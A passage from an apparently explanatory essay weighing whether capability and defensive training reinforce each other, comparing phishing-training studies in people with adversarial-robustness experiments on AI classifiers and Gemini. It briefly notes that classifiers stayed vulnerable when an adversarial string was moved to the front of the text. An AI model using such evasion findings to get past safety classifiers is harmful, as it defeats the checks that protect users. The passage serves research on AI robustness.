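Ho and colleagues also describe an earlier 15-month study of 14,000 employees, which found no benefit from similar training and some evidence of harm. In a smaller follow-up, training helped slightly, but no more than emails that only warned people about the consequences of failing again. Much of the benefit of such training may therefore come from reminding people that phishing exists.

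These results weaken the premise that specific defences protect people, at least when the defence is training. They do not affect the case for technical defences, such as the passkeys that would have protected Hunt. They also transfer poorly to AI, because a person can close a training page after ten seconds, while a model cannot cut its own training short. The phishing trial compared kinds of training, not people of different ability, so it cannot show whether more able people would have benefited more.

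### How strong is the case that capability and defence reinforce each other?

The controlled classifier experiments give fairly good evidence that larger models need fewer examples to become robust and cope better with a small change in the attack. They give no evidence that larger models gain more from the same amount of computing power. For leading models, the evidence is too indirect to settle the question, and Shi and colleagues' explanation of the Gemini results suggests that capability can make defensive training less effective.

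The evidence that more capable people gain more from defensive training comes mainly from a single experiment by De keersmaecker and Roets on how people respond to corrections. Studies of training show that its effects can be substantial or negligible, but they don't show whether more capable people benefit more.

Greater capability therefore seems to complement defensive training in some settings, but not to replace it. Even the largest classifiers stayed vulnerable when the string moved to the front of the text, so developers still have to anticipate roughly what attackers will do.
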